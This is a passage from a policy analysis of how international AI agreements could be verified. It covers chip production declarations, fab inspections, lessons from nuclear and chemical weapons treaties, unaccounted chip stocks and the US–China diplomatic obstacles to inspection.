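Fab records would still help, because inspectors need to know how many chips to look for, and production records are the best source for that total. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use are only as good as the share of all relevant chips they cover. If inspectors monitor 18 million H100-equivalents, they cover 90% of a world stock of 20 million but only 60% of a stock of 30 million.

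### What researchers have proposed

Most published designs for verifying AI agreements include some monitoring of chip production. An appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification describes, without recommending, a hypothetical system for checking a country's account of its AI chips. The system borrows three methods from nuclear verification. States would submit accountancy reports on their chips, inspectors would check that fabs were designed as declared, and monitors at the fabs' exits would look for unrecorded chips. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less, if the rules covered only compute-intensive AI development in data centres.

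*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods, including fab inspections. They suggest that inspectors could estimate an upper limit on a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would require little access, but the limit would be loose because the same machines also make phone processors. Inspectors could also take chips partway through production and check them for any security features the agreement requires.

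*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed list of options. Chipmakers would register their plants with a central body, and firms along the supply chain would document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview staff and audit inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of fab inspections as high and think inspections could begin in under a year. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and component parts as medium and think it could begin in one to three years.

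These ratings are less encouraging than they sound, because "high" means only that the authors know of no major technical obstacle. The authors also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating for fab inspections is plausible as a technical judgment, since fabs already keep the records, but it is little evidence that Taiwan, China or the United States would let the inspectors in.

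The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts many of these ideas into legal text. Under Article V, each state would have to submit a register of its larger groups of chips within 120 days, listing their location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by saying it had scrapped them.

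Article VI covers production. An international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of new chips, from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM through packaging, sale and installation. A plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's governing council, could also agree to limit annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. This limit would use fab records more directly than any other provision of the treaty.

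Article VI would also require the council's unanimous approval for sales of chipmaking equipment between member states. The United States could therefore block new machines for the Chinese foundry SMIC, and China could block them for TSMC's plants in Arizona. Either government might find this veto harder to accept than inspections.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the last three described here. Six would track chip production and seven would keep a registry of chip locations, but only three include fab inspections and only two would limit production. Several proposals would therefore rely on production figures without inspecting fabs to check them.

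### Official talks in 2026

No government is known to have proposed exchanging fab records. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which don't mention chips, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

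The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Making that promise doesn't require counting anything, and neither side could use production records to verify it.

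Chips may come up in US-China talks on AI anyway. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the talks relate to US chip export controls among the issues the two governments need to address. China would have little reason to declare its fabs' output to a government that is trying to restrict that output.

US allies might exchange production data more easily. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI and semiconductors, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its first participants included South Korea, which makes most of the world's HBM, and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML. Such a group could compare shipment records to find smuggled chips. Sharing records within the group would not reassure China, which was not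 among the governments that announced the initiative.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors already do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has the most developed system of national accounting. A state first reports all the nuclear material covered by its agreement, then reports changes at each facility within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. It also supplies each facility's design, so that inspectors know where material can enter and leave. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

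An AI agreement could treat each fab, die bank and packaging plant as a separate accounting area. Every shipment between two areas would then produce two figures, one from the sender and one from the receiver. The main difficulty would be deciding how large a gap between the figures matters. The IAEA bases its inspection goals on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. AI has no equivalent physical threshold. The parties would have to negotiate a threshold, and they might have to lower it as developers learned to train capable models with less compute.

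The IAEA's earlier inspection system concentrated on declared sites. Its best-known failure was in Iraq, which came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by strengthening the system. Under the Additional Protocol, states now declare more kinds of sites, and inspectors can more easily visit undeclared ones. National intelligence agencies supply many of the inspectors' leads. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. A domestic production return could similarly become the first stage of an international one.

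The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for handling commercial secrets, because it covers thousands of ordinary chemical plants. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules by risk and commercial use. Companies report to a national authority, and the state sends annual declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In the United States, BIS is the national authority for most industrial declarations and also receives the foundry reports.

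Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant declares its production of the listed chemicals with the widest commercial use only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. An AI agreement could similarly require exact counts of accelerator dies but only a range for phone processors. This would keep exact production volumes confidential for most of a foundry's business. But a state could then hide accelerators by declaring them as phone processors, so inspectors would still need to check a sample of product codes.

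The convention's confidentiality annex sets rules for handling what inspectors learn. The organisation must classify sensitive information and limit access to staff who need it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A state can accuse the organisation of a leak before a special commission, and the director-general can punish staff and lift their legal immunity. But the annex says the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff. A chipmaker whose yield data reached a competitor would therefore have no claim against the organisation for lost business. TSMC and its customers would probably want stronger terms.

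The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the main precedent for monitoring factory exits. For 13 years, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could inspect designated sites that had once produced banned missiles. Inspectors watched the perimeter and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They did not need to enter the factory, which makes the method attractive for a fab.

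Chips are much easier to carry out of a factory than missiles, though. One person can lift a carrier of 25 wafers, which at the example fab's yields would supply about 530 accelerators, or nearly 1,100 H100-equivalents. Monitors at a fab's exits would have to search every van and many bags, and an X-ray wouldn't easily distinguish an accelerator wafer from a phone wafer. The monitors would need the fab's own records to know what each carrier should contain.

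### Chips made before reporting began

Even perfect reporting from now on would miss the chips that already exist. The United States faced a similar problem with plutonium. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the Department of Energy reconstructed the country's production and use from 1944 to 1994. It found that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes and still had 99.5. It could explain another 9.2 tonnes, most of which had gone into weapons tests or waste, or been consumed in reactors.

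That left about 2.8 tonnes of plutonium unaccounted for, which is 2.5% of the total and about 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The department blamed imprecise measurements, material stuck in pipes and equipment, poor estimates of waste, and clerical errors. A later update lowered the figure to 2.4 tonnes. None of this suggests theft, but no other country could use these accounts to rule out a hidden stock large enough for several hundred bombs.

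If a reconstruction of AI chip production were equally accurate, a 2.5% gap in a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 500,000, enough for fifty data centres of 10,000 each.

Governments might reconstruct chip production more accurately than the Department of Energy reconstructed plutonium production. Machines have counted individual dies, whereas the department had to calculate much of its plutonium output from how its reactors had run. The period to reconstruct is also shorter, because about 94% of AI compute ever sold dates from the past three years. TSMC could search its records for the product codes of known accelerators and report the number of working dies for each. The packaging firms could then report the number of finished units.

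Finding the chips would be much harder than counting them, because thousands of companies in many countries have bought accelerators, whereas one government owned nearly all American plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how much outsiders can trace. They describe the figures as chip counts, although the total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents.

| | Millions | Share of total |
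|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 | 17% |

Epoch AI had also identified the facilities that house 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Governments could do much better because they can demand sales records and question distributors. Even then, some errors would remain, such as the false customer name on the Sophgo orders.

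At recent growth rates, the old chips' share of cumulative sales would fall to about 16% after two years, so they would soon hardly matter to an agreement that limits each country's share of compute. Scher and colleagues argue that they would still matter to a ban on dangerous training, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 100,000 hidden chips could do what would take 900,000 today. Their draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training as well as the chips themselves.

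### Countries that own chips but don't make them

The United Arab Emirates buys large numbers of accelerators but has no fab that makes them. It would have no production to declare, so other parties would have to check its holdings against what exporters say they sent. If Taiwan declared that it had exported 200,000 accelerators to the UAE, and the UAE declared only 150,000 imports, inspectors would know to look for the other 50,000. This comparison works only if both governments count the same unit and record the true destination.

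A duty that applied only to fabs would also seem unfair. Taiwan would have to admit inspectors to its most valuable factories, while a country with a comparable amount of compute would only fill in a form. Countries with fabs would probably insist that buyers open their data centres to inspectors in return. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives buyers a reason to accept. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would refuse sales to non-members by default, so a country without fabs would need to join to be sure of getting chips.

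Declarations get more complicated when a fab in one country makes chips for a designer in another. If both countries counted the same dies as their own production, the world total would be too high. The simplest rule is that the country where the fab is located declares the dies. For Nvidia's chips, Taiwan would declare what TSMC made, and the United States would supply the TPP. The United States could also ask Nvidia how many good dies it received, and the two governments could then compare figures from companies with different interests.

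Taiwan's status is a further difficulty, because China claims the island and would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement might solve the legal problem, but it would not make Taiwan comfortable with inspectors who report to a council on which China has a veto, and TSMC's fabs are far more important to Taiwan's economy and security than its reactors are.

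### Fabs that nobody declares

A country could try to avoid declarations by building a secret fab, and it would not need to make many wafers. At the example fab's yields, about 250 wafer starts would supply a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that fab starts more than 300 wafers a day. A secret fab with a quarter of the example fab's die yield could supply the same data centre with 1,000 wafers.

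The equipment would be much harder to hide. A fab that makes a few hundred advanced wafers a year still needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does, along with clean rooms, pure chemicals, a lot of power and experienced engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today or in the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also think such a project would be very hard to hide, and suggest watching the hundreds to thousands of people with relevant expertise as well as the sites. But they warn that highly capable AI systems might eventually help a country develop another way to make chips.

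Both judgments seem sound for a completely secret plant, but a country that wanted to cheat would do better to use a declared one. It could make accelerator wafers on a research line or in a part of a commercial fab that supposedly makes something else. An agreement that exempted research and pilot lines because of their small output would leave out the most convenient places to cheat. Countries should therefore declare these lines, count their test wafers, and open their scrap to inspection.

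### Inspectors from a rival country

Chipmakers worry about disclosure at home, but they would worry much more if the inspector came from a rival country. A trained engineer walking through a fab could learn which machines it uses, how many of each it has and where wafers pile up. The fab's records would reveal more, including yields and the order of the steps.

Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. That information was very sensitive, but it didn't help either country build better weapons. Information about how TSMC gets a high yield at 3 nanometres, by contrast, could directly help SMIC, and inspectors who learned it would still know it whatever a treaty required.

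US law would be an obstacle too. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national may need a licence even if nothing leaves the country. A Chinese inspector on the production floor in Arizona could easily see such technology, so the treaty would probably need an exemption.

China would have a further reason to refuse, because a list of the machines in SMIC's fabs would show which foreign suppliers the company still depends on. The United States could use the list to tighten its export controls. A truthful declaration might therefore do China more harm than a false one, unless the agreement limited how governments could use the information. China might reasonably ask for some relief from the controls in exchange.

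Inspectors could do much of their work without entering the production area. At the packaging plant they could count dies, see which products they go into and examine the failed ones, and they would learn less about how the fab makes transistors. For short-notice inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", under which the host can cover equipment, switch off screens and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. A fab could do the same, and could keep its detailed records sealed by a cryptographic commitment until inspectors challenged a particular lot. States could also agree on inspectors from third countries, although few neutral people know enough about advanced fabs.

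These measures would reduce the leaks but make the count less accurate. Exposure logs, for example, are among the best evidence of undeclared production, but they also reveal how the fab works. Routine access to them would probably be unnecessary for an agreement about totals, but it would be necessary for one that had to rule out a few hundred hidden accelerators.

### Is the supply chain narrow enough?

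The main reason for optimism is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most of them. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and three companies make most high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could halt new production at these few sites if monitoring failed, though a government would hesitate to close fabs that also supply chips for the world's phones.

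China's own production is the most serious objection. SMIC has made dies for Huawei's accelerators without extreme-ultraviolet machines, so records from TSMC and ASML would not show how many it produced. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could similarly avoid detection through customs data by making chips at home or using older ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's growing supply chain but still consider monitoring feasible.

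If China let inspectors in, they would probably not need to visit many more sites, because its advanced production is also concentrated in a few fabs. The draft treaty would make the task somewhat larger than necessary, because it also controls trade in ordinary chips made at 28 nanometres or below, a much wider category than AI chips. China's consent is doubtful. If the supply chain ran entirely through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the United States could monitor China's chips with its allies' help. It loses this leverage as China makes more of its own chips, and export controls give China a strong reason to do so.

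The other objection concerns existing stocks, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to fail first. They cite an estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres using more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. A country could divide a hidden stock among many ordinary buildings. Inspectors could use fab records to estimate how many chips were missing, but would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies to work out which buildings to search.

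Chinese production is still small by world standards. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is less than 4% of its estimate for Nvidia, so a world total built from TSMC's records alone would be only slightly too low. But in an agreement with China, other governments would most want to cover Huawei's chips.
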